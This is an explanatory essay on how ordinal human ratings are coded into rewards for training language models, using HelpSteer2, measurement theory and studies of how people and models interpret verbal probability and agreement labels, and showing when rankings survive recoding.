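# Rewards built from ordinal human ratings: which conclusions survive a rescaling

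## How a rating becomes a reward, and what it means to rescale it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgements of their outputs. In one common version, people rate each output on a short ordered scale, developers turn the ratings into numbers, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that its outputs earn higher numbers. It is clear from the category names that "very good" is better than "good", but not by how much. A developer who writes 5 for "very good", 4 for "good" and 3 for "fair" makes the step from fair to good exactly as large as the step from good to very good, usually without evidence about the size of either. Some conclusions from the ratings would be the same with any other numbers in the same order, while others could change, and telling which are which takes a little measurement theory.

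### From a mark to a trained model

Suppose a rater reads a chatbot's answer and marks it "good", the fourth of five ordered categories. The developer then converts the mark to a number, and all later calculations use only that number. The conversion follows a coding, which assigns a number to each category. If the coding runs from 1 to 5, "good" becomes a 4, and if it runs from 0 to 4, "good" becomes a 3. A gap is the difference between the numbers assigned to two adjacent categories, and in both of these codings every gap is 1.

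Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) published a set of such ratings in *HelpSteer2*, together with the instructions to raters and the training recipe, which few developers do. These materials are detailed enough to follow one rating from start to finish. Newer datasets exist, including NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3*, but other researchers went on using the HelpSteer2 ratings, for instance in *Steerable Pluralism* (2025).

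About 1,000 raters in the United States read pairs of answers to the same prompt, one after the other, and scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For helpfulness, 4 means extremely helpful, 3 mostly helpful with some room for improvement, 2 partially helpful, 1 borderline unhelpful and 0 not useful at all. No category is called "good", but a rater who thought an answer was good would presumably pick 3.

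Three raters first scored each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored it, which brought the average to 3.41 raters per answer. The team then kept the three scores that agreed best and took their mean. Wang and colleagues explain in conference slides that this limits the effect of outliers. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 4 have a mean of 0.8 because of a single outlier, while the three that agree best have a mean of 0. If even the best three differed by more than 2 points, as with 1, 2 and 4, the team dropped the item, which removed about a tenth of the samples. All the filtering stages together removed about half of the annotations and left 21,362 rated answers, with a mean helpfulness of 2.87.

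The next step is to train a reward model, which learns from human feedback to assign any output a single number, the reward. Wang and colleagues took an existing language model, Llama 3 70B, added a final layer that outputs one number per attribute, and trained it to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the combined ratings. Under squared error, the best prediction for a group of answers that the model cannot tell apart is the mean of their scores. If half of them scored 2 and half scored 4, the model learns to predict 3, the same number it would learn if they had all scored 3 ("mostly helpful").

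Five predictions are not yet one reward. The team collapsed them into a "goodness" score:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They picked these weights because they best separated preferred from rejected answers on a benchmark for reward models. In an example from the rating guidelines, the prompt asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema. One answer, a long list of remedies that breaks off mid-word, gets 3, 3 and 4 on the three attributes. Another, which tells the user that body and soul may be tainted, gets 1, 0 and 3. A reward model that reproduced those ratings exactly would give the first answer 6.15 and the second 2.00, out of a possible 7.6.

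Last comes the policy, which is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs. The reference policy is its starting point, here a model that had already learned from about 100,000 example conversations. In one of several training runs the team subtracted the mean goodness of the HelpSteer2 answers from each score, divided by the standard deviation, and used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation to push the policy towards a high value of

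average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from the reference policy)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. The team set β, the weight of the penalty for this movement, at 0.003. A rating of "mostly helpful" therefore slightly changes the probabilities of future answers, by an amount that depends on numbers nobody asked the rater about.

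Many reward models learn from comparisons instead, where a rater picks the better of two answers. They need a rule that connects picks to rewards, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one output to another is a logistic function of their reward difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward of A. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) train such a model by minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over the choices that raters made. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number to both leaves the probability unchanged. That number can vary from prompt to prompt, so a reward of 4 on one prompt need not indicate a better answer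 than a reward of 2 on another.

### Ordinal and interval scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens introduced the vocabulary for describing what a number on a scale means. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had argued for seven years over whether anyone can measure human sensation, without resolving its disagreement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed asking what kind of measurement something is instead of whether it is measurement at all. To identify the kind, he checked which changes to the numbers leave the scale able to serve all its previous functions. Such a change is an admissible rescaling.

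On an ordinal scale the numbers carry only order, so any strictly increasing function is admissible. Stevens's classic case is the hardness of minerals. On an interval scale differences can be compared as well, and the only admissible rescalings are a shift and a positive stretch, x′ = ax + b with a greater than 0. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in this way. Applied to the helpfulness item, the two kinds of freedom look like this:

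| Category | HelpSteer2 coding | Shifted and stretched (20x + 20) | Squared (x²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not useful at all | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Borderline unhelpful | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Partially helpful | 2 | 60 | 4 |
| Mostly helpful | 3 | 80 | 9 |
| Extremely helpful | 4 | 100 | 16 |

If the ratings form an interval scale with equal steps, the second and third columns are equally good, and the fourth is wrong because its squared coding has gaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the ratings are ordinal, all three columns are equally good, as are infinitely many other codings that keep the categories in the same order.

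Stevens thought that most scales in psychology were ordinal and that, strictly speaking, nobody should compute means or standard deviations on them. But he granted the practice "a kind of pragmatic sanction" because it often leads to fruitful results, and added that these statistics are in error to the extent that the scale's steps are unequal. Statisticians still dispute the strict rule, but the definitions of the scales do not depend on it.

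The HelpSteer2 ratings are hard to classify as ordinal or interval. Wang and colleagues call them "ordinal scores" and give that as the reason for measuring agreement with quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa, which weighs a disagreement between 0 and 4 sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1. Order alone can justify giving the larger disagreement more weight, but not sixteen times as much. Wang and colleagues also had raters score answers in pairs, partly so that a much better answer would get a much higher score, which asks raters to judge distance as well as order. So the ratings may well carry more than order. But the procedure has no operation for checking that the step from 2 to 3 equals the step from 3 to 4, and on Stevens's account an interval scale requires one.

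### Meaningful statements

Under the standard criterion, a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity does not change under any admissible rescaling of the numbers in it. *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (Suppes, 1959) gave an early version of this criterion, and *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) put it in the form that became standard.

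If it was 10 °C yesterday and 20 °C today, the Celsius reading has doubled, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 50 and 68 degrees, a ratio of 1.36. The statement "today is twice as hot as yesterday" is therefore meaningless in the technical sense, because its truth depends on the scale. "Today is hotter than yesterday" is true on both scales. Ratios of differences also survive the conversion. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three days at 60, 79 and 99 °F, where the first change is 0.95 times the second, as it also is in Celsius. The claim that the mean maximum temperature was higher in January than in February survives too, because conversion applies the same shift and positive stretch to both means and so preserves their order.

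A meaningful statement can be false. *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement* quotes an example from F. S. Roberts, the claim that he weighs more than the elephant in the zoo. This is false in kilograms, pounds and every other unit, and it is meaningful because changing the unit doesn't change whether it is true.

Naming the scale gives a numerical comparison a definite truth value. "Today's Celsius reading is twice yesterday's" is unambiguous and true, and a developer could likewise make the 0–4 coding part of the definition of the reward. But Suppes and Zinnes point out that the Celsius statement describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice. If the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could distinguish Fahrenheit from Celsius, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd. For ratings, the corresponding experiment is not absurd, because evidence about how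 people space the categories could favour one coding over another and so shrink the set of admissible rescalings. Without such evidence, fixing the coding by definition makes the result reproducible but no less arbitrary.

Perrier (2025) writes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluation "rarely engages with modern measurement theory", and asks for scales whose type and invariances are stated. He is discussing how models are tested, but the same criticism applies to the rewards used to train them.

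### One scale or several

Applying the definition requires counting the scales a statement involves. Fisher (2004), in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, quotes a version by Roberts in which "every scale in the statement" undergoes an admissible change.

A common rescaling applies one function to all raters' scores, while an individual rescaling applies a separate function for each rater or each criterion. For example, suppose two weather stations report 25 and 70 degrees. If both use the same scale, the second place is warmer, whichever scale it is. If each may use its own, the 25 could be Celsius and the 70 Fahrenheit, about 21 °C, which would make the first place warmer. The conclusion that the first station was warmer today than yesterday holds in both cases, because it involves only one station. Individual rescaling is the harder test because it includes common rescaling as the special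 case in which all the functions are the same. Any conclusion that survives individual rescaling therefore survives common rescaling, but a conclusion that survives common rescaling may not survive individual rescaling.

Both kinds are possible in HelpSteer2. The raters worked from the same written descriptions of each category, which is a reason to treat their scores as lying on one scale. But their agreement on helpfulness was only 0.465 at first, where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified the guidelines, discarded outlying scores and removed raters who often disagreed with the rest. Low agreement is only weak evidence of private scales, however, because two people can read the categories identically and still disagree about the answer they are rating.

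The helpfulness rating "mostly helpful" and the correctness rating "mostly accurate and correct" are both coded as 3, but only the coding makes them equal. Suppes and Zinnes discuss the claim that weight plus height is the same for everyone in a group. The claim is meaningless because it can be true in kilograms and centimetres but false in pounds and centimetres. The goodness score is the same kind of sum. Changing its weights can correct for some rescalings. For example, if someone doubled all the correctness scores, halving their weight of 0.8 would undo the change. But no choice of weight can undo a rescaling that makes some gaps between correctness scores larger than others.

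### Where the coding can matter

The coding can make a difference at four points between the rater and the policy, and each raises its own question.

How far apart raters place the labels they choose from is an empirical question. If raters placed "partially", "mostly" and "extremely helpful" at equal distances, and all raters spaced them the same way, an equally spaced coding would be correct, and most of the worry about rescaling would go away.

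When ratings are averaged, a different coding might change which answer has the higher mean. HelpSteer2 also uses the numbers before averaging. Its 2-point limit on disagreement between raters treats a split between "not useful at all" and "partially helpful" as being as serious as one between "partially" and "extremely helpful". A different coding might therefore change which three raters' scores are averaged and which prompts stay in the dataset.

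The fitted reward depends on those means and on additional assumptions, and a reward model trained on recoded ratings might not rank new answers in the same order. A reward model trained on comparisons uses no category codes but still produces distances between rewards. Suppes and Zinnes show that several formulas fit the same comparison probabilities. Some yield a ratio scale, others an interval scale or a scale that is fixed except for an added constant, and they find no reason besides convenience to choose one formula over another. It is therefore unclear how much of a reward difference reflects the raters and how much comes from the logistic curve.

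The optimisation takes the distances between scores as given. HelpSteer2 standardised the goodness score, so shifting or stretching all the ratings equally would cancel out before reaching the policy, but changing the gaps between ratings unequally would not. It is an open question whether two reward models that order every pair of answers the same way, but differ in the distances between them, would train the same policy.

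## What numbers people attach to words such as "likely" and "good"

Researchers have asked people to put numbers on words since at least the 1960s. Most have studied probability words, because percentages give people an obvious scale. A participant sees a term such as "likely", alone or in a sentence, and names the percentage it conveys.

Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, published what is probably the largest open dataset of this kind. More than 5,000 people took an online quiz in which they gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases and picked the more probable phrase in each of ten pairs. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, computed summary figures from the answers, including these:

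| Phrase | Mean (%) | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19.0 | 5–30 |
| Might happen | 40.0 | 15–60 |
| About even | 50.0 | 50–50 |
| Realistic possibility | 57.0 | 25–80 |
| Probable | 71.4 | 60–85 |
| Likely | 72.6 | 60–85 |
| Highly likely | 85.3 | 75–95 |
| Almost certain | 94.0 | 90–99 |

Most participants were educated native English speakers, so other groups may answer differently. For these participants, the phrases are unevenly spaced. On a four-point scale of "unlikely", "might happen", "likely" and "highly likely", the average meanings would be 21, 33 and 13 points apart, whereas the usual coding makes the three steps equal.

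### The order of the terms is stable on average

In *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) reviewed 24 studies in which laypeople gave numbers for a total of 145 terms. They pooled the averages where they had enough data, and got 10% for "rare", 18% for "unlikely", 43% for "possible", 72% for "likely" and 84% for "very likely". Kucharski's quiz, which was not about health, gave almost the same averages as the review for "unlikely" and "likely".

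*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combines 21 articles in a meta-analysis of 35 expressions. The average probability people assigned to an expression ranged from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite". The paper also describes an earlier study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants put 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them considerably different numbers.

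When two groups put the terms in the same order but give them different numbers, one set of numbers is a rescaling of the other, so the difference can affect conclusions about distances but not about order.

Vogel and colleagues go further and conclude that the interpretations follow a straight line, because their 35 averages are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 100%. But that evenness depends on which terms researchers happened to study, and it does not guarantee equal steps between any given set of five labels. In this list, the step from "perhaps" (50%) to "reasonably possible" (62%) is 12 points, while the average step is 2.6.

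Individuals can also disagree about the order of two phrases even when the average order is stable. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that people split almost evenly over whether "could happen" or "might happen" is more probable. The language model Claude Fable 5 wrote *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis of the same data in which "likely" ranked above "probable" in only 53% of 473 direct comparisons.

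Rescaling preserves order, so it cannot account for reversals of this kind. Suppose one person puts "probable" at 70% and "likely" at 80%, and another puts "probable" at 80% and "likely" at 70%. A function that turned the first person's numbers into the second's would have to send 70 to 80 and 80 to 70, so it could not be increasing. Even a method that rescales each rater's numbers separately cannot reconcile the two.

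It is hard to tell how many people rank two phrases in opposite orders, because a near-even split could also come from everyone guessing. Participants clearly guessed some of the time. When a participant's own percentages for two phrases differed by less than 5 points, their choice between the phrases matched those percentages only 73% of the time, compared with 99% when the percentages differed by more than 40 points. Lasting disagreements about order are therefore most plausible between near-synonyms, which a sensible rating scale would not include together.

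### Steady individuals who disagree with each other

A word such as "likely" covers a range of probabilities, which a single percentage doesn't show. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, therefore measured a curve for each person and phrase, showing how well each probability fits the phrase. Each person's curves were stable over time, but they differed substantially between people.

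An individual rescaling is useful if a rater means roughly the same thing by "likely" every week, because there is then a fixed meaning to estimate and correct for. But a steady meaning can still be vague. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, mention physicians for whom "possible" spans 63 percentage points. A person with such wide, overlapping ranges might call one event "possible" and a slightly less probable event "likely". Relabelling the categories can't remove this imprecision.

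People attach very different numbers to the same word. In the four studies that gave individual ranges, Andreadis and colleagues found estimates from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10 to 100% for "common". Even study averages ranged from 7 to 21% for "rare" and from 34 to 71% for "common". Vogel and colleagues found statistically significant differences between studies for 29 of their 35 expressions.

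Some of the extreme answers are probably mistakes. Kucharski discards percentages more than four standard deviations from a phrase's mean, in case someone read "highly unlikely" as "highly likely". The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is less affected by such mistakes, and for "likely" it still runs from 60% to 85%. As long as two people put the words in the same order, their disagreement over the percentages is an individual rescaling.

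### The same word in different contexts

The numbers also depend on context. Andreadis and colleagues found that people put the probability of a "rare" side effect or illness at 14% if it was mild and 10% if it was severe. The figures for "common" were 50% and 43%. Andreadis and colleagues call the effect modest, and it is small compared with the differences between people.

The numbers people attach to these words differ more between subject areas. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, had 924 members of the public read sentences from US intelligence reports, and the average best estimate was 29% for "unlikely" and 73% for "likely". They contrast these figures with the 44% and 54% that Budescu and colleagues found using sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The estimates for the two words were 44 percentage points apart in the first experiment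 and 10 in the second. The participants and the official definitions also differed between the experiments, so the subject matter may explain only part of this difference.

Readers also bring expectations about the event, for example from its base rate (how common such events are). Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, describe work by Belem and colleagues in which language models gave the same expression a higher number when they judged the statement it accompanied to be true. People did the same, but to a lesser degree.

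Within one context, a shift in the numbers people attach to words is a rescaling if it keeps the words in order. But if a dataset mixes contexts, and "likely" means 54% in some rows and 73% in others, no single coding of the word can give both numbers. A developer would need a separate coding for each context, and rating datasets that mix medical questions with requests for poems usually have one coding for everything.

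### From "likely" to "good"

Words of quality have attracted much less of this work. The nearest evidence concerns the agreement labels on questionnaires. Hancock and Volante (2020), in *Quantifying the qualities of language*, recruited 102 students, excluded eight, and had the rest place twelve labels on a slider from −100 to +100. Seven-point questionnaires often use six of these labels around a neutral midpoint:

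| Label | Mean position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | −71.3 | 56.8 |
| Disagree | −50.6 | 49.2 |
| Slightly disagree | −14.0 | 33.1 |
| Slightly agree | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| Agree | 64.4 | 35.3 |
| Strongly agree | 90.0 | 19.6 |

With the neutral point at 0, the six steps between adjacent ratings are 21, 37, 14, 26, 38 and 26. Coding the ratings from 1 to 7 assigns every step the same size, although the largest is 2.7 times the smallest.

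The disagreement half of the table is somewhat suspect. On a slider that ends at −100, a standard deviation of 57 around a mean of −71 is possible only if some students put "strongly disagree" on the positive side. Those answers look like errors, and they pull the mean towards the middle. Hancock and Volante suggest that people find negative numbers hard to use. On the agreement half, they found no significant departure from equal spacing. The study is therefore moderate evidence that the steps are uneven, but poor evidence of their exact sizes.

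Students differed clearly in how widely they spread the labels. Those who placed the agreement labels far from zero tended to do the same with the disagreement labels (a correlation of −0.59), while others kept all the labels near the middle. Stretching one student's numbers, the simplest kind of individual rescaling, would make them partly match another's.

Among the findings on probability words, the order of the terms should carry over best to labels such as "good" or "mostly helpful". The order may be even firmer for these labels, because a rating form prints its categories in order, and a rater who sees "mostly helpful" listed above "partially helpful" is unlikely to reverse them. The differences between people and contexts probably carry over too, since they appear with many kinds of words and nothing about them seems specific to probability.

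The particular numbers people attach to probability words do not carry over to words such as "good". A probability can be checked outside the questionnaire, by counting how often events that people call 70% likely happen, but helpfulness has no comparable quantity. A slider on which someone places "good" at 70 is itself a rating scale, and its steps may be as uneven as those of the words. Seeing the labels in a printed list can also encourage people to space them evenly, which seeing phrases in isolation does not, and the evidence on numbered scales is directly relevant to this effect.

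Participants in these studies also do a different task from raters: they read a word and produce a number, while a rater forms an impression and picks a word. Jaffe-Katz, Budescu and Wallsten (1989) cite an experiment in which people judged the same events in words and in numbers, and the numerical judgments were more reliable and consistent. So these studies may understate the noise in a rater's choice of category.

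Negative wording further complicates scales such as HelpSteer2's, which switches from "borderline unhelpful" to "partially helpful" between its second and third categories. Wintle and colleagues found that best estimates varied more for "unlikely" (a standard deviation of 21 points) than for "likely" (13 points). But Hancock and Volante found the reverse for probability words on a scale from 0 to 100, and in Kucharski's data estimates for the two words vary about equally. This evidence is too mixed to assume that raters disagree more about the negative categories.

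### Language models that turn words into numbers

A developer might have a language model convert raters' verbal judgments into scores, or use the model itself as a rater. The numbers attached to the words then come from the model. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to give each of 11 expressions a number from 0 to 100, ten times per expression. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people.

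On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and they matched people closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Their numbers for the other expressions were higher. The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people at 37. The models also placed opposites more symmetrically around 50. Their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96, while the human averages add up to 85. Because the order is the same, replacing people with models would, on average, be a rescaling.

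Individual models can be less consistent. In another test, Petridis and colleagues gave a model a number, asked for a phrase that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average, and Llama 3 8B's by 27.7. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25, so Llama 3 8B and three other small models did worse than if they had ignored the phrase. Such a model has no dependable mapping between words and numbers to correct. Larger models in the same family generally had smaller errors, and current models may well do better than any of those tested.

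Asking for an explanation made most models more self-consistent but increased the differences between models. A developer who switched models could therefore change the gaps between categories without noticing, even if each model gave consistent answers.

The earlier models in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) matched people less well. Out of 17 phrases, GPT-3.5 differed significantly from a sample of 123 people on 11, and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points from the human median, though its medians for "about even" and "almost certain" were the same as people's.

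Tang and colleagues also repeated the questions in Chinese, and GPT-3.5's median for "we doubt" moved by 65 points. A move that large on a 100-point scale must cross 50, so the phrase meant better than even odds in one language and worse than even odds in the other. Unless "about even" moved with it, the two phrases switched order, which no rescaling can undo.

### Conversion tables

Several organisations have tried to standardise such words with a table that assigns each one a range of probabilities. European Commission guidelines for medicine leaflets define a "rare" side effect as one with a probability of 0.01% to 0.1%, and a "common" one as 1% to 10%. Andreadis and colleagues found that laypeople take "rare" to mean about 10% and "common" about 59%. Laypeople and the Commission put the two words in the same order, but their numbers for "rare" differ by a factor of at least 100.

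Wintle and colleagues tested whether the way a table defining probability words is presented affects how people interpret them. They used the US intelligence community's guidelines, in which "likely" means 55 to 80%, and randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of a report. One group saw only the words, another could click a link to the table, a third could hover over a word to see its range, and the last saw the range in brackets after the word. Everyone gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability the report's writers meant.

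The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one, as a share of the total span of both. For example, if a participant gives 1–15% for "very unlikely", which is officially 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points out of a total span of 19, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words only, 39% with the link, 40% with hovering and 66% with brackets. Fewer than half of the participants with the link opened the table. Even with the range printed beside the word, 18% of best estimates fell outside it.

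Budescu and colleagues had found the same pattern with the climate panel's terms, though fewer estimates matched the panel's ranges. Wintle and colleagues report that best estimates in that work fell within the ranges 21% of the time when readers saw only the words, 19% when they could also consult a table of the ranges, and 30% when the ranges appeared in brackets beside the words. The rates are probably lower partly because the panel's ranges overlap. Its "likely" means anything above 66%, which includes everything that counts as "very likely".

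A rating guideline is like a conversion table in that it tells raters what each category should mean. These experiments involved readers of reports, who have less training and less incentive than paid raters, but the results suggest that each category's definition should appear next to the button that selects it, and that some raters will still depart from it.

### Two raters who write "likely correct"

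Suppose a developer wants the reward to equal the probability that an answer is factually correct, and raters express that probability in words. Rater A means 60% by "likely" and 75% by "highly likely", while Rater B means 85% and 95%. Rater A's numbers are the 10th percentiles in Thimons's figures and Rater B's are the 90th, so neither rater is an outlier, and both rank "highly likely" above "likely".

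The developer's table assigns a number L to "likely" and a larger number H to "highly likely". If both raters write "likely correct" about an answer, the average reward is L, whatever percentages they had in mind. Those percentages average 72.5%, so setting L to 72.6, the average in the quiz, would make the reward for this answer almost exactly right.

Suppose rater A uses "likely correct" to mean a 60% chance and rater B uses it to mean 85%. If two raters like A give one answer this label and two raters like B give it to another, both answers receive the same number, L. Whatever value the developer picks for L will be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points for one of the answers.

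With two words in play, the table can also lose or reverse the order of answers:

| Who rates the answer | What they write | Average of what they mean | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A "likely", B "highly likely" | 77.5% | (L + H) / 2 |
| A and B | A "highly likely", B "likely" | 80% | (L + H) / 2 |
| Two raters like A | Both "highly likely" | 75% | H |
| Two raters like B | Both "likely" | 85% | L |

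The first two answers tie under every table, although the raters on average think the second is more likely to be correct. The last two are ranked in the wrong order under every table that keeps H above L. Training on these rewards would favour the answer whose raters thought it had a 75% chance of being correct over the one whose raters thought it had an 85% chance.

This can happen whenever different people rate different answers, as they did in HelpSteer2. Mixed panels reduce the error. Suppose all raters think an answer has an 80% chance of being correct, and each picks the word that they take to mean something closest to 80%. A writes "highly likely" and B writes "likely". If the quiz averages are used to convert the words to numbers, the reward is 79. Two raters like A would have produced 85.3, and two like B 72.6.

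A statistical correction that applies a separate increasing function to each rater's scores could in principle remove the difference between raters A and B, because they order the words the same way. It could not remove a difference between raters who order the words differently, or correct for a "likely" whose meaning changes with the topic of the prompt.

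## When a difference between two average ratings survives every recoding

Even if all raters mean the same thing by each category, the developer's choice of coding can change which of two answers has the higher average.

Ten raters using a five-point scale might give answer A ten 3s and answer B four 5s and six 2s. Under the usual coding of 1 to 5, B has the higher average, 3.2 to 3.0. If the developer instead codes the categories as 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, which keeps them in the same order, A's average rises to 4.0 while B's stays at 3.2. Training on the first pair of averages would favour an answer that four raters loved and six found poor, while training on the second would favour one that everybody found middling. The ratings alone don't determine which coding is right.

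A third answer, C, gets six 3s and four 4s. It beats A by 3.4 to 3.0 under the first coding and by 4.2 to 4.0 under the second, and no coding that keeps the categories in order can put it behind A. Rewriting the average shows why C's lead over A survives every such coding while B's does not.

### Counting the ratings above each boundary

To get the code for any rating, start at the lowest code and add one gap for each category boundary that the rating lies above. In the 1-to-5 coding, for example, a 4 is the lowest code plus three gaps of 1. The average of a set of ratings works the same way, except that each gap counts only for the share of ratings above it:

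average = lowest code + g₁S₁ + g₂S₂ + g₃S₃ + g₄S₄

Here g₁ is the gap between categories 1 and 2, S₁ is the share of ratings above the boundary between them, and the other terms follow the same pattern. All of B's ratings lie above the lowest boundary and 40% lie above each of the other three, so B's average in the 1-to-5 coding is 1 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 3.2.

Subtracting A's average from B's cancels the lowest code and leaves

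average of B − average of A = g₁D₁ + g₂D₂ + g₃D₃ + g₄D₄

where each D is B's share above that boundary minus A's share. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, use this decomposition on surveys that ask people how happy they are. The problem arises with anything people rate on such scales, but according to *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) much of the methodological work has concerned wellbeing.

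For the three answers, the shares are:

| Boundary between | A above | B above | C above | B minus A | C minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 100% | 40% | 100% | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 0% | 40% | 40% | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| 4 and 5 | 0% | 40% | 0% | +0.4 | 0 |

B's lead over A is therefore 0.4g₃ + 0.4g₄ − 0.6g₂. When every gap is 1, the lead is +0.2. Under the second coding, where the gaps are 1, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, it is −0.8. C's lead over A is 0.4g₃, which is positive for any positive gap.

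### The dominance condition

The ratings determine the difference in shares above each boundary, and the developer chooses the gaps between adjacent codes, which can be any positive numbers. Two averages therefore keep the same order under every increasing coding exactly when one set of ratings stochastically dominates the other, meaning that at least as large a share of its ratings lies above every boundary.

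Suppose first that C's ratings dominate A's, so that none of the differences in shares is negative. Each difference multiplies a positive gap, so the sum cannot be negative, and it is positive if the shares differ at any boundary. If the shares are equal at every boundary, the two answers have the same distribution of ratings and tie under every coding.

If neither set dominates, as with A and B, then A has the larger share above at least one boundary and B has the larger share above at least one other. Suppose the gap at a boundary where A is ahead is M, and every other gap is 1. A large enough M gives A the higher average, because M multiplies A's advantage at that boundary while the rest of the sum stays the same. Doing the same at a boundary where B is ahead gives B the higher average. Both codings keep the categories in order, so order alone cannot determine which set has the higher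 average.

How large M has to be depends on the ratings. For A and B, only the boundary between 2 and 3 favours A. If the other gaps stay at 1, A wins once this gap exceeds 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. In general, the threshold is the sum of the differences in the leader's favour divided by the sum of those against it. No coding can reverse the order unless its largest gap is more than that many times its smallest, because the coding least favourable to the leader puts the largest gap at every boundary where the leader trails and the smallest gap everywhere else. A ratio of 1.33 is small compared with the 2.7 in Hancock and Volante's agreement labels.

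A developer can therefore use a weaker test than requiring agreement under every coding. *How Much Does the Cardinal Treatment of Ordinal Variables Matter?* (2021) presents a method for checking whether an estimate keeps its sign across a range of plausible codings.

When two answers have the same number of ratings, you can check for dominance by sorting each set from lowest to highest and comparing them position by position. C's sorted ratings are never below A's, so C dominates A. B's lowest rating is below A's lowest and its highest is above A's highest, so neither A nor B dominates the other. HelpSteer2 usually averages three scores, which is enough for a recoding to reverse a ranking. An answer with scores of 1, 3 and 3 has a higher average than one with 2, 2 and 2 (2.33 versus 2.00), but the order reverses if the gap between "borderline unhelpful" and "partially helpful" is more than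 twice the gap between "partially" and "mostly helpful".

Two categories, such as thumbs up and thumbs down, have only one boundary between them, so one set of ratings always dominates the other and no recoding can reverse their averages. With more categories, the order of many pairs depends on the coding. C leads B by 3.4 to 3.2 in the 1-to-5 coding, but if the top category counts as 6 instead of 5, B leads by 3.6 to 3.4. The only fixed ranking among the three answers is C above A, and the size of that lead still changes, from 0.4 under the first coding to 0.2 under the second.

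### The sign of a regression coefficient

Researchers often use the slope of a linear regression to measure how ratings change with another variable, such as answer length. This slope can be split up by boundary, just as a difference between averages can. Each boundary has its own slope, found by replacing every rating with 1 if it lies above the boundary and 0 if it does not, then regressing these values on length. The slope for the coded ratings is the sum of the boundary slopes, each multiplied by its gap. Kaiser and Vendrik show that this also holds when the regression controls for other variables, and that recoding cannot change the slope's sign if and only if all the boundary slopes have the same sign. If longer answers got fewer ratings of 1 and also fewer ratings of 5, whether length appeared to help would depend on the coding.

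Their main example uses US surveys from 1973 to 2006, in which people described themselves as "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". A rise of one unit in the logarithm of national income per head was associated with a fall of 5.4 percentage points in the share answering "very happy" and 2.5 points in the share answering "not too happy". With codes of 1, 2 and 3, average happiness therefore fell slightly as income rose. It rises instead if the gap between the two lower codes is more than 2.11 times the gap between the two upper codes, but no coding makes that rise statistically significant, even at the 10% level. A developer comparing a few hundred ratings could likewise find that recoding reverses a difference when neither direction has much support.

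Schröder and Yitzhaki (2017), in *Revisiting the evidence for cardinal treatment of ordinal variables*, argue that common ways of analysing wellbeing data are open to this kind of reversal. The working-paper version, Schroeder and Yitzhaki (2015), states the condition in terms of a curve. The curve orders people from the lowest rating to the highest and shows, at each point, how far the running total of the other variable falls short of what it would be if the two were unrelated. If the curve crosses the horizontal axis, some increasing recoding of the ratings flips the sign of a simple regression coefficient. At a category boundary, the height of the curve equals the covariance between the other variable and being above that boundary, so a crossing means that this covariance is positive at some boundaries and negative at others.

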